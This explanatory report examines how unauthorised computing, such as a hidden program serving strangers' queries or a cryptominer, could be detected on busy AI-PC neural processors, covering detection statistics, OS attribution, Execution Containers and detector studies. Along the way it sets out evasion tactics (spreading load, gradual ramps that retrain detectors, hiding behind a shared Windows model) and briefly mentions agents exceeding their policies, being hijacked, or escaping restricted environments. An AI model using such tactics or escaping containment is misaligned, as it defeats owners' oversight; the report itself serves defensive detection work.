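| Processor | Average | σ | d | Readings with extra load that a detector catches, at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 2% | 1 | 5 | 99.6% |
| Busy but steady | 30% | 1 | 5 | 99.6% |
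| Busy and erratic | 30% | 20 | 0.25 | 1.9% |

The last column assumes that readings follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. This is only a rough guide for the erratic processor, because its load cannot fall below zero. Keeping false alarms to 1% requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average load, which is 4.3% on the quiet processor, 32.3% on the steady one and 76.5% on the erratic one. An extra five percentage points of load almost always pushes a reading over the threshold on the quiet and steady processors, but on the erratic one it raises the chance of crossing only from 1% to 1.9%.

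The third step of the argument depends on somebody raising the alarm threshold, but these figures show that doing so does not always make detection worse. If a quiet processor becomes busy but steady, nearly every reading crosses the old threshold of 4.3%. Somebody has to raise the threshold to 32.3%, and the detector then works as well as before. On an erratic processor, raising the threshold to 76.5% makes the detector almost useless against small loads.

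Extra work is also harder to detect when an intruder spreads it out. The program that answers strangers' queries from two to four in the morning uses two hours of processor time. If it runs at full load on a quiet processor, the readings jump from 2% to 100%, and d is 98. If it spreads the same work over the whole day, it adds 8.3 percentage points to each reading, so d is 8.3 on the quiet processor and 0.4 on the erratic one.

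Variation that the detector can predict does not hide extra work. An office laptop's neural processor might be 60% busy for eight hours a day and idle for the other sixteen. Its use then averages 20% over the day, with a standard deviation of 28 points, so an extra 5 points gives a d of only 0.18. But a detector could compare the reading at 3 a.m. with readings at the same time on other days. If those readings have a standard deviation of only 1 point, d is 5 again.

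A record of which programs were running would help in the same way. If it let the detector predict 99% of the erratic processor's variance (the square of its standard deviation), the unexplained σ would fall from 20 to 2 and d would rise to 2.5. Predicting 90% would raise d only to 0.8, so the record would have to be nearly complete.

### Which background work is erratic?

The next table matches the background work described earlier to the three processors. The matches are inferences from how each feature works.

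| Background work | Likely pattern on the NPU | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Listening for a wake word | Near zero, since a smaller chip does the work | Quiet |
| First indexing of a full drive | Close to 100% for hours or longer | Busy but steady, with little room for extra work |
| Recall, while somebody uses the PC | Follows changes on the screen | Erratic by day, quiet by night |
| Scam checks and message suggestions | Short bursts | Quiet, except around a call or message |
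| An AI agent working overnight | Depends on the task | Busy and erratic |

An intruder's work is hardest to detect alongside the agent's, because the agent's load is hard to predict and the agent runs when the processor would otherwise be quiet. Extra work could also be hard to detect on an NPU like the one Stubkjaer reported, whose load swung between 0 and 80%. If that NPU spent half its time at each extreme, its average load would be 40% and the standard deviation 40 points, so d for an extra 5 points would be 0.125.

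A regular swing is much less of a problem, because the detector can average each reading over a longer period. If an NPU works for thirty seconds of every minute, one-second readings are all either 0 or 100%, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. One-minute readings are all 50%, with a standard deviation of zero.

### Watching for longer

Averaging also helps when the variation is irregular, since high and low readings partly cancel out. The average of n independent readings has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the separation becomes:

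d × √n

For the erratic processor, taking 144 readings multiplies d by 12, the square root of 144, which raises it from 0.25 to 3. At one reading every five minutes, that takes 12 hours. To catch 99% of cases with a 1% false alarm rate, d has to reach 4.65, which takes 346 readings, or about 29 hours. An intruder who needs the machine for months would gain little from delaying detection by a day or so.

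But readings taken close together are rarely independent. If the processor is busy with indexing now, it will probably still be busy in five minutes, so the next reading adds little information. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring readings is 0.9 and fades steadily with distance. Then n readings give about as much information as n/19 independent ones, and reaching a d of 3 takes 2,736 readings, or nine and a half days. Taking a reading every second would not shorten that time much, because neighbouring readings would be even more alike.

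Processor load can have busy and quiet spells on every timescale from seconds to days, and averaging then reduces the variation more slowly. If the variation shrank with the fourth root of the number of readings instead of the square root, the erratic processor would need 12⁴ = 20,736 readings, or 72 days.

Averages can also hide short bursts. *EdgePace* (Mei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies devices on which a language model shares memory with other programs. Monitors of memory traffic typically report an average over a short interval, such as 20 milliseconds, and a burst within that interval can delay a program while the average stays below the warning threshold. The same applies over a day. A job that runs at full load for 72 minutes adds only 5 percentage points to the daily average, but 100 points to the readings taken during it. A detector therefore needs to check averages over several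 different periods.

### When nobody knows the average exactly

Everything so far assumes that the detector knows the processor's normal average. Suppose instead that its estimate is typically wrong by 5 points. More readings reduce the effect of ordinary variation but do nothing to correct the estimate:

d = s / √(σ²/n + 5²)

For an extra load of 5 points on the erratic processor, 144 readings now give a d of 0.95 instead of 3. More readings bring d closer to 1 but never above it. The steady processor's d also stays at about 1.

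Radio engineers have the same problem when they look for a weak transmission by measuring total power, because they have to know how much of that power is noise. *Eigenvalue based Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio* (2008) simulated a signal one hundredth as strong as the noise and increased the number of samples from 40,000 to 180,000. The extra samples made the signal easier to detect when the noise level was known exactly, but they made almost no difference when it was uncertain, and false alarms were then far above the 10% limit. The paper's own methods, which use correlations in the received signal instead of a known noise level, improved with more samples. A detector on a PC might do better by looking for a pattern, such as a job that starts at two every night, than by measuring the total load.

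*BCI-Walls* (2022), which applies the idea to brain–computer interfaces, gives a formula for the weakest signal that longer averaging can reveal:

smallest detectable signal ÷ noise = ρ − 1/ρ

Here ρ is the largest factor by which the estimated noise level might be wrong in either direction. For a processor, the baseline takes the place of the noise. If the detector estimates the baseline at 30% and could be wrong by a factor of up to 1.1, the true baseline lies between 27.3% and 33%. A long-run average of 33% could then mean a baseline of 33% with no extra work, or a baseline of 27.3% with 5.7 percentage points of extra work, and observing the processor for longer would not show which.

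At a baseline of 2%, the same uncertainty hides only 0.4 percentage points of extra work. A higher baseline therefore makes extra work harder to detect when the detector's error grows in proportion to the baseline, even if the processor's load is perfectly steady. This proportional error is a better reason to worry about rising baselines than their height alone.

The baseline is easy to misestimate. Last month's average no longer applies after a software update adds a feature or the owner copies 50 GB of files from an old laptop. If unauthorised work was already running when the detector recorded its baseline, the estimate was too high from the start.

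### When most alarms are false

Even a detector with a high separation can produce mostly false alarms if unauthorised work is rare. Suppose 1 laptop in 10,000 is compromised, and a detector catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. Among a million laptops:

- 100 are compromised, and the detector flags 99 of them
- 999,900 are not, and the detector flags 9,999 of them

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are genuine, or about 1 in 100. A detector that caught every compromised laptop would add one more genuine alarm. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would help far more, because it would leave about 100 false alarms, and about half of all alarms would be genuine.

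The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to overlook how rare the thing being looked for is. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied it to computer security in 2000. The paper imagines a small office network that produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even a detector that never misses an intrusion must wrongly flag no more than 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine.

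At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that at that rate nobody would care when one went off. No experiments had tested this in computer security at the time, but research on operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. Laptop owners have less training than these operators and less reason to keep checking.

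More legitimate background work can make unauthorised work harder to detect by increasing false alarms. Axelsson predicted that faster computers would produce more records of harmless activity, while intrusions would probably grow more slowly. Suppose a detector checks each background job separately and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 legitimate jobs. If the number of legitimate jobs rises from 20 to 200 a day, the owner goes from one false alarm every 50 days to one every five days on average, although the detector is just as accurate on each job. If the amount of unauthorised work stays the same, the share of alarms that are genuine falls by up to a factor of ten.

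Mei and colleagues tested a simple threshold for warning when memory traffic on a busy device was about to make camera software miss a deadline. A threshold of 28 GB a second caught 45% of the missed deadlines, but 94% of its warnings were false. A lower threshold caught more, but most of its warnings were still false. The experiment didn't include unauthorised work, but a detector for such work that relied on a single threshold could fail in the same way.

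*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, which delay a response until there is more evidence, because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. In the example of a million laptops, a second independent alarm on the same machine would raise the chance that it is compromised from 1% to about 50%, and a third would raise it to 99%. In practice, repeated alarms are often not independent. A slow indexing job that caused the first alarm may well cause the next two.

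### Sudden steps

A load that starts suddenly is easier to find than one that was there all along, because the detector can compare the machine with its own recent past. Even a very small step can show up this way. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) simulated readings whose average rose by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th. The change was too small to see on a graph, but a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum) detected it 60 readings later. The average delay with the same settings would be over 200 readings.

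CUSUM keeps a running score. Each reading raises the score if it fits the extra load better than the normal baseline, and lowers it if it fits the baseline better. The score never falls below zero, and the detector raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. On the erratic processor, with an extra load of 5 points, each reading changes the score by:

(reading − 32.5) / 80

The 32.5 is halfway between the normal average of 30 and the new average of 35, and the 80 is σ²/s, or 400/5. A reading of 50% adds 0.22 to the score, and a reading of 20% subtracts 0.16. Before the extra work starts, the score falls by an average of 0.03 per reading, so it stays near zero. Afterwards it rises by an average of 0.03 per reading.

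A lower threshold finds the change sooner but causes more false alarms. When Xie and colleagues considered halving theirs, they found that it would have caused a false alarm at the 112th reading, long before anything had changed. They also give a formula for the average delay when false alarms are rare. For normally distributed readings it becomes:

delay ≈ ln(readings between false alarms) / (d²/2)

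With one false alarm in 10,000 readings, or about one every five weeks, the formula gives a delay of 295 readings, or about a day, on the erratic processor. This overestimates the delay, and a closer approximation gives about 150 readings, or half a day. On either of the other two processors, the first reading after the change would usually be enough to detect it.

An intruder could avoid a sudden step by increasing the load gradually. Suppose the load grows by 0.1 points a day, reaching 5 points after 50 days, and the detector updates its average every week, in which time the load rises by 0.7 points. On the steady processor, 19 independent readings of a 0.7-point rise would bring d to 3, which takes about an hour and a half. On the erratic processor it would take about 7,300 readings, or 25 days, by which time the detector would have updated its average three times to include the added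 load. Axelsson lists this as a known weakness of detectors that learn what is normal, since an attacker can train them to accept the attack.

The detector cannot simply stop updating its average, because legitimate software also causes steps. New processes appeared on Yaemish's laptop after a Windows update, and a detector could correctly have reported the change, but not as an intrusion. The date of a step is still useful, because the owner can check what the machine installed that day.

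### A chip with no time to spare

A very busy processor has little room for extra work, so an intruder's jobs start to delay legitimate ones. If jobs arrive at random and vary in length, a simple queueing formula gives the average time a job takes, including its wait:

time to finish = processing time / (1 − share of time busy)

Raising the load from 30% to 35% makes jobs take 8% longer, which nobody would notice, but raising it from 90% to 95% doubles the time they take. Unauthorised work during a first indexing run that keeps the NPU near 100% would therefore lengthen the indexing or slow down a video call, even if the load reading hardly changed.

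*Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) measured this kind of delay for an AI model that shared a CPU with other work.

| Other load on the CPU | Average time per inference | Time that 99% of inferences stayed within |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| 25% | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| 50% | 57.8 ms | 115.8 ms |
| 75% | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| 100% | 70.9 ms | 117.0 ms |

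A 25% load more than doubled the average inference time and made the slowest inferences take about six times as long, so a detector would get a clearer signal from occasional slow jobs than from the average. Times stopped rising above 75% load, so the delay is a poor measure of exactly how much extra work there is. The effect largely disappeared when the model ran on a different processor. Under a combined load on the CPU, memory, disk and Bluetooth, the model took 10.6 ms on the GPU and 104 ms on the CPU.

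Processors that share memory can still slow each other down, as in the phones described earlier. Mei and colleagues ran software for four cameras on a small Nvidia computer. A background job that was mostly arithmetic hardly affected the software. A job that constantly moved data through memory made the slower camera frames take 1.52 times as long, and the software missed 73% of its deadlines. With a real language model of 1.5 billion parameters running instead, it missed 18%. Language models use memory more heavily when writing answers (decode) than when reading prompts (prefill), so an intruder's model is more likely to slow down other software during decode.

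Software can avoid most of this interference. *Inference in the Shadows* (Xin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes Sereno, a system that gives way to the apps in use when they need memory bandwidth. EdgePace, built by Mei and colleagues, divides a model's work into pieces averaging about 2 ms and pauses between them when other software is waiting for memory. On a OnePlus 13 phone, this cut missed camera deadlines by 91%, and the model kept 90% of its speed. An intruder could use the same method to limit interference, with a similarly small loss of speed.

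EdgePace times its pauses by reading CPU counters that record how often a program waits for memory. A detector could read the same counters to check whether legitimate programs are waiting more than usual. The effect of the extra work on other software may be more predictable than the total load.

Heat is a slower sign of sustained work. *Phase Matters* (2026) reports that heat made a phone's CPU take 1.3 to 2.1 times as long to run a model under sustained load. A long game or a hot car would also slow the phone, so the owner would have to rule those out first.

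### Comparing similar machines

A company with many identical laptops can compare them with one another, so it does not need to know in advance how busy their processors should be. If a Windows update raises average use from 2% to 30% on all of them, a laptop at 35% still stands out, provided the laptops' averages normally differ little. An extra load of 5 points has a d of 5 if the standard deviation between laptops is 1 point, but a d of only 0.5 if their owners use them very differently and the standard deviation is 10 points. This method should therefore work better for identical classroom PCs than for the laptops of staff with varied workloads.

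Researchers have already used such comparisons on phones to find apps that waste energy. Oliner, Iyer and colleagues, in *Carat*, describe an app that occasionally sends rough measurements of battery use to a server, along with the phone's model, operating system and running apps. According to slides from the University of Helsinki (2016), the server makes two comparisons:

- It compares phones that run an app with phones that do not. If the app's users have higher energy use, the app is a "hog".
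- It compares one phone that runs the app with other phones that run it. If that phone uses more energy than the others, it has a "bug".

Carat makes each comparison using 95% confidence intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true averages, and reports a problem only if the ranges do not overlap. Oliner reported that Carat found all the energy bugs in a controlled experiment and thousands of cases among more than 250,000 users. Carat needed only occasional, rough measurements from each phone because it combined so many of them.

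Comparing many devices also brings back the base-rate problem. When one phone is compared with a very large group, the group's confidence interval is so narrow that a normal phone will fall above it by chance about 2.5% of the time. One comparison for each of 250,000 normal phones would produce about 6,250 false alarms. Carat's users could tolerate some false alarms because the usual advice was to close or restart an app, but an accusation of unauthorised use would need stronger evidence.

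The choice of comparison also determines which intruders a detector can find. When ESEA's anti-cheating program contained a Bitcoin miner, comparing one player's machine with other players' might have shown nothing unusual, because they were all mining. Comparing it with similar machines that did not have the program would have shown the difference. If an intruder altered a part of Windows that every PC has, there would be no PCs without that part to compare against, and the detector would have to rely on records from before the change.

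## Can the operating system tell which program is using the neural processor?

The operating system can usually tell which program is using the neural processor (NPU). Windows can identify the process that sends each job to the NPU, and since mid-2026 owners of some newer PCs can see this in Task Manager. But that process is sometimes a Windows service that runs models for many programs, and Task Manager shows only current activity. Android's shared AI service counts each app's use separately and rejects requests from apps that aren't on the screen.

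### Why names matter more than the total

Suppose a laptop's NPU is busy for 40 minutes between two and three in the morning. On other nights the figure has been anywhere from 5 to 50 minutes, because the owner's AI agent gets different tasks, so the total is unremarkable. Now suppose the operating system splits it by program:

| Program | NPU time, 2–3 a.m. | Usual range |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's agent | 33 minutes | 5–45 minutes |
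| File indexing | 4 minutes | 0–10 minutes |
| PhotoHelper | 3 minutes | 0 minutes |

PhotoHelper's three minutes are hidden in the total but obvious on their own line. The σ in d = s/σ is now the variation in PhotoHelper's own use, which was zero, so the three minutes would stand out just as clearly if the agent were far more erratic. Complete attribution would therefore defeat the argument that a busy baseline hides extra work, because nobody would need to look at the total.

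PhotoHelper may only be sorting the owner's photos, but the owner at least knows which program to investigate.

### From the app to the chip

To run a model on the NPU, Microsoft recommends that developers use Windows ML, a part of Windows that chooses a suitable chip for them. A request from a photo editor, for example, takes this route:

1. The photo editor gives Windows ML a model and a picture.
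2. Windows ML passes them to ONNX Runtime, the software that works through the model's operations.
3. ONNX Runtime uses an "execution provider" to translate the operations for a particular maker's chips. Qualcomm and Intel each have their own.
4. The execution provider hands the work to the NPU's driver, which follows a common Windows standard, the Microsoft Compute Driver Model.
5. The NPU does the arithmetic, and the result returns to the photo editor.

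Windows can record usage at two points on this route. ONNX Runtime can log how long a model took to load and how long each inference took. Further down, Windows Performance Recorder can log the traffic between Windows and the NPU's driver, including which process submitted the work and which of its functions were running at the time.

The driver is a better place than Windows ML to look for unauthorised work. A program can avoid Windows ML by using the chip maker's software directly, but it would normally still need the driver.

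A useful record has to cover the GPU and CPU too, because Windows ML may switch to one of them if the preferred execution provider fails.

### Task Manager's new columns

Task Manager originally showed a single usage percentage for the whole NPU. Developers could already see usage by process in Microsoft's performance tools, starting with the May 2024 version, but few owners would have known to install them.

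The breakdown reached Task Manager in a preview update on May 26, 2026. TechRepublic reports that the general update of June 9 brought it to Windows 11 versions 24H2 and 25H2. Microsoft's *June 23, 2026—KB5095091 (OS Build 28000.2340) Preview* (2026) added it to a newer version, 26H1. In August, *MC1457685* (2026), a Microsoft notice to administrators, still limited the change to "some newer devices".

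| Column | What it shows for each program |
|---|---|
| NPU | How much of the NPU it is using |
| NPU engine | "Compute" or "Neural", depending on the chip and driver; both mean the NPU is working |
| NPU dedicated memory | Use of memory that belongs to the NPU alone; empty if the NPU has none |
| NPU shared memory | Use of ordinary system memory for NPU work |
| GPU engine | "Neural" if it is using AI circuits inside the GPU |
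| Isolation | Whether it runs in an AppContainer, a restricted environment |

The NPU and isolation columns are optional, so an owner has to right-click a column heading to switch them on. The Users page can also show NPU use for each account.

According to *Windows 11 Task Manager features for visibility into AI workloads*, the columns let helpdesk staff find out why an AI app is slow, developers check that a model runs on the intended chip, and other users save battery power, for instance by pausing heavy background tasks until the laptop is plugged in. The guide does not mention looking for unauthorised work, but the columns suit that too, because an owner looking for heavy tasks to pause might find one they didn't recognise.

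Even an accurate process name may not identify the code being run. One of the guide's screenshots shows a process called Python using the NPU, but a process with that name can run any script written in the Python programming language. To identify the script, the owner would have to look up the command that started the process, which Task Manager can display in another optional column.

### A live reading is not a log

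The program that answers strangers' queries from two to four in the morning would appear in the NPU column while it ran. After it stopped, the column would show 0% for it, or it would no longer be listed.

Task Manager's App history page adds up some kinds of resource use over time, but Microsoft's release notes list the new columns only for the Processes, Users and Details pages. Windows Performance Recorder can capture the whole night, but somebody has to start the recording beforehand, so it helps only an owner who is already suspicious.

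A basic log would take up little space. If Windows recorded the NPU use of 20 programs every five minutes, it would store about 2.1 million readings a year, or 8 MB at four bytes each. Program names and timestamps would add to that, but not enough to matter on a modern disk. Lakeside Software's tool already keeps a history of this kind for companies deciding who needs an AI PC. Neither Microsoft's Task Manager guide nor its developer guide mentions a built-in Windows log of this kind.

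Security software does not automatically receive the NPU readings either. On November 17, 2026, Microsoft released the Windows endpoint security platform, which lets security products monitor a PC from outside the kernel, the core of the operating system, by receiving events and blocking some of them. Many of these products run code in the kernel, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

Microsoft's *What's next* says the first release can monitor files, processes, the registry (Windows' database of settings) and the Object Manager, which tracks the system resources programs use. It does not list NPU activity. A security company could collect NPU data another way, as Lakeside does, but it would have to build that method itself. Few products use the platform yet. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release versions by the end of 2026, while CrowdStrike's version and a preview of Microsoft Defender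 are due in early 2027.

The events on the list could still reveal an intruder. A security product might detect that an unfamiliar program started at two in the morning and opened a 4 GB file, which could be a model's weights. It could not determine from those events how long the NPU then ran. If the intruder used a model that Windows had already loaded, the program might not need to open a large file.

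### When a shared service does the work

Many programs can share Phi Silica, the small language model in Windows. Microsoft's *KB5096568* describes it as serving both Windows features and apps, so an app can use it without supplying its own model. Sharing one model saves disk space and memory, but it makes it harder to tell which program is using the neural processor.

Suppose a mail program asks Phi Silica to summarise a message, and a malicious program asks it to answer a stranger's question. A Windows process runs the model in both cases, so Task Manager would probably list all the NPU time under that process. Recording NPU use at the driver would have the same weakness, because the Windows process also submits the work.

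This limits how much the new columns would have helped the owners who could not explain their NPU's activity. Several had already found WorkloadsSessionHost in the process list. The columns could have shown that it was using the NPU, but not which feature or app had requested the work.

Even people who answer support questions disagree about what this process is. On Microsoft's forum, Le (2026) told an owner that it was not a core Windows process and was almost always tied to Dev Home, a pre-installed app for programmers. Fuerte (2025) linked it to the Windows Workload Manager. MSI calls it part of Windows' own AI system and warns that the "End task" button will not close it. MSI is probably right, since owners stopped the NPU activity by disabling the Windows AI service. An owner who followed Le's advice might remove a harmless app and leave the cause running.

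Browsers add another layer, because only Chrome can tell which website sent a prompt to the model it downloaded.

A shared service can track which app makes each request, as Android's AICore does. AICore runs one copy of Google's Gemini Nano model for all apps. Muntenescu and Gaymond (2026), in *Gemini Nano on Android*, explain that AICore queues the apps' requests and attributes the battery use of each request to the app that made it. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* describes two limits that depend on this tracking. AICore rejects an app's requests if it makes too many in a short time, and can also reject them if the app has used too much battery over a longer period, such as a day.

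AICore must count each app's use separately to enforce these limits. Windows' service has to return each answer to the program that requested it, so it could presumably keep a similar count.

AICore does not keep prompts or answers after handling a request. This protects users' privacy, but it means the record shows how much each app used the model and not what for. If a note-taking app used its quota to answer strangers' questions, the record would look the same as if it had summarised a lot of notes.

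Apple's systems provide only partial information about which program is using the Neural Engine. The iPhone's battery settings list energy use by app, and developers can record Neural Engine activity with Apple's Instruments tool. In 2025, however, the Mac's Activity Monitor had columns for each program's CPU and GPU use but none for the Neural Engine. Apps can also send prompts to a language model that Apple supplies, and it is unclear whether the battery list attributes that work to the app.

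### Who may compute in the background?

An operating system can also refuse background work, which leaves less work to attribute to particular programs. Google allows an app to use Gemini Nano through these functions only while the app is on the screen. Android normally lets an app keep working off the screen if it shows a notification, as a music player does, but a Gemini Nano request made this way fails with the error BACKGROUND_USE_BLOCKED.

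This restriction is a policy, not a technical limit. In 2025, Google attributed it to a "current lack of background usage quota", which suggests that the company might allow some background use later.

On an Android phone, the program that secretly answers queries at night could not use Gemini Nano in this way while the program was off the screen. One obvious way for a malicious developer to get around this rule is to build an app that people leave on the screen overnight, such as a bedside clock. The app could send prompts until it reached its quota.

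The other is to avoid AICore. Google's rule for Gemini Nano does not cover models that developers run themselves on Android with Google's LiteRT-LM software. Android's general limits on background work still apply, and the app has to supply the model. Gaymond, who manages Android's AI products, says the smallest useful language models are about 1 GB, so the download would be conspicuous. He also describes developers processing large batches of data overnight while the phone charges. Under the current rule they would need their own models for that, and an intruder's app could look much like theirs.

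iOS normally suspends an iPhone app soon after the owner leaves it. A developer can request background time, but iOS schedules it, and long jobs often have to wait until the phone is charging. Apple also limits how often an app can use Apple's language model from the background. A hidden app could therefore get some work done but could not rely on getting two hours every night.

Windows gives ordinary desktop programs much more freedom. Once installed, a program can start with the computer and run all night without a visible window. It can supply its own model and use whichever chip is available.

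| Route to a model | Can it run off the screen? | Whose name does the record give? |
|---|---|---|
| Android app using Gemini Nano | No | The app's |
| Android app with its own model | Within Android's general limits | The app's |
| iPhone app using Apple's model | Yes, but Apple limits it | Unclear |
| Windows program with its own model | Yes | The program's |
| Windows program using Phi Silica | Probably | Probably the Windows service's |

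An intruder who runs a separate model on a PC has complete control over it, but the name of the intruder's program appears in the NPU column. Using Phi Silica instead would probably hide the name, but would limit the intruder to a small model whose answers few strangers would pay for.

### Execution Containers for agents

AI agents create a different attribution problem, because an agent often works through its owner's account and its actions can look like the owner's. To address this, Microsoft previewed Execution Containers in June 2026 and released them fully in October. A developer or administrator writes a policy listing what an agent may use, and Windows enforces it.

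*Microsoft Execution Containers* gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent may change the site's files but only read the server's settings. If it tries to change the settings because that seems quicker, Windows should block the attempt. The agent does not control the policy, so it cannot give itself more access.

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two main forms of isolation. Process isolation keeps the agent in the owner's session but restricts the files and network addresses it can reach. Session isolation gives the agent a separate user account, and Windows attributes everything in the container to that account. The NPU column on Task Manager's Users page should show the agent's work separately from the owner's, at least when the agent runs its own model. If the agent uses Phi Silica instead, the work may again appear under a Windows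 process.

For agents that stay in the owner's session, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes tags that mark the processes an agent starts. Some of the management tools are not yet available. In October, Microsoft said that Entra, its account system for organisations, would "soon" help separate agents' activity from people's. Millward reports the same timing for controls in Intune, which companies use to manage their PCs. These tools are mainly for organisations, so they will help the owner of a home laptop less.

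Microsoft describes the policies as covering files and network destinations, not processor time. An agent that stayed within its policy could therefore keep the NPU or GPU busy all night. A strict network policy could still stop a hijacked agent from answering strangers' queries, because both the queries and the answers have to travel over the network. It would not stop an agent that exchanged messages through an approved website.

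Execution Containers also have no effect on programs that run outside them, and an intruder has no reason to use one. Task Manager's isolation column is little help in finding such programs, because many legitimate desktop programs also run without an AppContainer.

Some agents may also escape the containers. Microsoft notes that language models are getting better at escaping restricted environments, and plans a stronger version that runs each agent in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

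### What the record assumes

All these records come from the operating system, so they are only as reliable as it is. Malware that controls the kernel could hide its process from Task Manager or change the figures. It could also run its code inside a legitimate process, so Windows would attribute the work to the wrong program.

A simpler disguise, such as a malicious file named WorkloadsSessionHost, is easier to catch. The owner can right-click the process and choose "Open file location", which may show that the file is in the wrong folder. Le recommended this step for a different reason, but it is sensible here too. The owner can also check the file for Microsoft's digital signature.

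Even if the operating system identifies the right program, that program may be doing unauthorised work. ESEA's Bitcoin miner, for example, ran inside a program that players had installed on purpose.

The owner also has to trust the company that made the operating system. Microsoft supplies both Task Manager and much of the background AI that appears in it. An owner who suspects Microsoft of running work without permission cannot rule that out with Microsoft's own readings. A power meter at the socket would independently measure the computer's total power use, but it would not show which program was responsible, and it could easily miss an extra watt.

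The company also learns more about its customers from more detailed records. Gerke's *Windows 11 überwacht verwendete KI-Agenten* reports that Windows 11 apparently now records which AI coding agents and development tools people use, and that the data goes to Microsoft. A log of every program's NPU use would help an owner find an intruder, but it would also reveal when the owner works and with which tools. Keeping the log on the device would reduce the privacy risk, although malware there could then try to alter it.

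An outside inspector would have less reason to trust the record than an owner who wants it to be accurate. Someone running prohibited work on their own PC has a strong motive to falsify the record and, as the machine's administrator, can replace the operating system.

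## How well do detectors find unauthorised work on busy machines?

Some detectors find more than 90% of cryptocurrency miners on busy machines, but only if their developers tuned them to that model of machine and gave them more information than the total load. Detectors do much worse when malicious code runs inside an ordinary program. In the closest test involving AI, a detector found every episode of hidden training on a data-centre GPU, but only three kinds of work were permitted on that GPU. None of these experiments used a neural processor or looked for unauthorised inference.

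### Miners beside games and music

*STRIKE* (2026), a classification of cybercrimes, lists unusual CPU or GPU activity as a common sign of cryptojacking, especially on an idle machine. The sign is less useful while the owner is playing a game. In *CapJack*, Ning, Wang and colleagues tested detection during gameplay, using Dell PCs and the Coinhive miner.

They first looked for the miner in Task Manager. The browser running it had 17 entries, none using more than 7.8% of the CPU, so they could not tell which one was mining.

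They then took 12 readings every second, including CPU time, memory activity, network packets and disk use. They recorded a miner, a music player, a video, a game and a web browser for 30 minutes each, one at a time. They trained several detectors on these recordings, then tested the detectors on mixtures of programs running together.

One detector, a standard image-recognition network, identified 97% of samples correctly when each program ran alone. On samples that mixed several programs, it reported a cryptocurrency miner in 23% of those that contained one and 25% of those that did not, so its alarms were no help in finding miners. A similar network trained on mixed samples detected 59% of the miners, but it also reported one in 40% of the samples that had none.

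A capsule network did far better. Computer scientists designed this type of network to recognise overlapping objects in a picture, such as one handwritten digit on top of another. Although it had learned only from programs running alone, it found 99% of the miners in mixtures, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It missed more miners as more programs ran at once:

| Programs running at once | Same PC | Different PC model | Same phone | Different phone model |
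|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tested | not tested | 98% | 88% |
| 2 | 99% | 90% | 97% | 86% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 95% | 85% | not tested | not tested |
| 5 | 92% | 81% | not tested | not tested |

The figures for different models were measured after the detector had been adjusted to the new machine. Without that adjustment, a detector trained on one Dell model found only 21% of the miners on another. The adjustment needed less than a minute of readings, but someone had to label each reading as mining or not mining. The owner of a laptop that might already have a hidden miner could not label them reliably.

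Combining seven overlapping readings, which takes 11 seconds, raised detection above 99% and brought the false alarm rate below 1%. But a detector that runs all day would still check about 7,900 of these 11-second periods, so even a false alarm rate of 0.5% would produce about 39 false alarms a day on each machine.

Ning and colleagues varied the miner, the machine and the number of programs, but did not report how detection changed with the miner's speed. The miner's steady load helped detectors most, and a slower miner would produce a smaller load.

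### Miners at reduced speed

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoGuard*, did vary the speed. They used Linux cloud servers rather than consumer machines, but kept them busy with heavy web and database traffic. They collected 123 samples of real mining malware and compared several detectors, including one based only on CPU usage and one, CryptoGuard, based on system calls. A system call is a request from a program to the kernel, for example to open a file.

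The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of miners a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100%.

| Miner's CPU use | Detector using CPU usage | CryptoGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| 50% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| 25% | 33.3% | 97.7% |
| 12.5% | 33.3% | 98.2% |

The first detector went from working almost perfectly at 50% CPU use to failing at 25%, where it scored exactly 33.3%. A detector that gave the same answer for every process would get that score if half the processes were miners and the score was the average for the two groups. The first detector had therefore probably stopped telling miners from other processes at all.

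System calls worked better because a miner makes much the same calls at any speed. Running slowly can even create a recognisable pattern. One family of miners keeps its CPU use low by repeatedly calling the kernel function that lets other programs run first, and CryptoGuard could learn that pattern.

These scores are probably higher than a laptop owner could expect. The servers ran a handful of well-known programs under steady artificial traffic. Park and colleagues trained the part of CryptoGuard that picks out suspicious machines on the first 168 seconds of their recordings and tested it on the last 90, so the training data already included the same miners running beside the same programs.

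Consumer graphics cards pose a similar problem, because games and 3D software also keep them busy. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) compares mining programs with the 3D program Blender, a graphics benchmark and the game Elden Ring on a Windows 11 PC with an Nvidia card. The miners were legitimate programs that criminals also use, not live malware. According to the paper, some malicious miners go idle when the owner opens Task Manager. Malware on an NPU could do the same, which is another reason to keep a log.

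Noise from other programs is a known weakness of detectors based on performance readings, according to *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025). A simple threshold on CPU use flags legitimate pages that occasionally run a heavy task and misses miners that stay below it. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (2018) suggests avoiding part of the problem by giving each browser tab a fixed allowance of CPU minutes. This limits each tab's total use without requiring the browser to identify which pages are mining. Android's limits on Gemini Nano work in a similar way.

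### Malicious code inside ordinary programs

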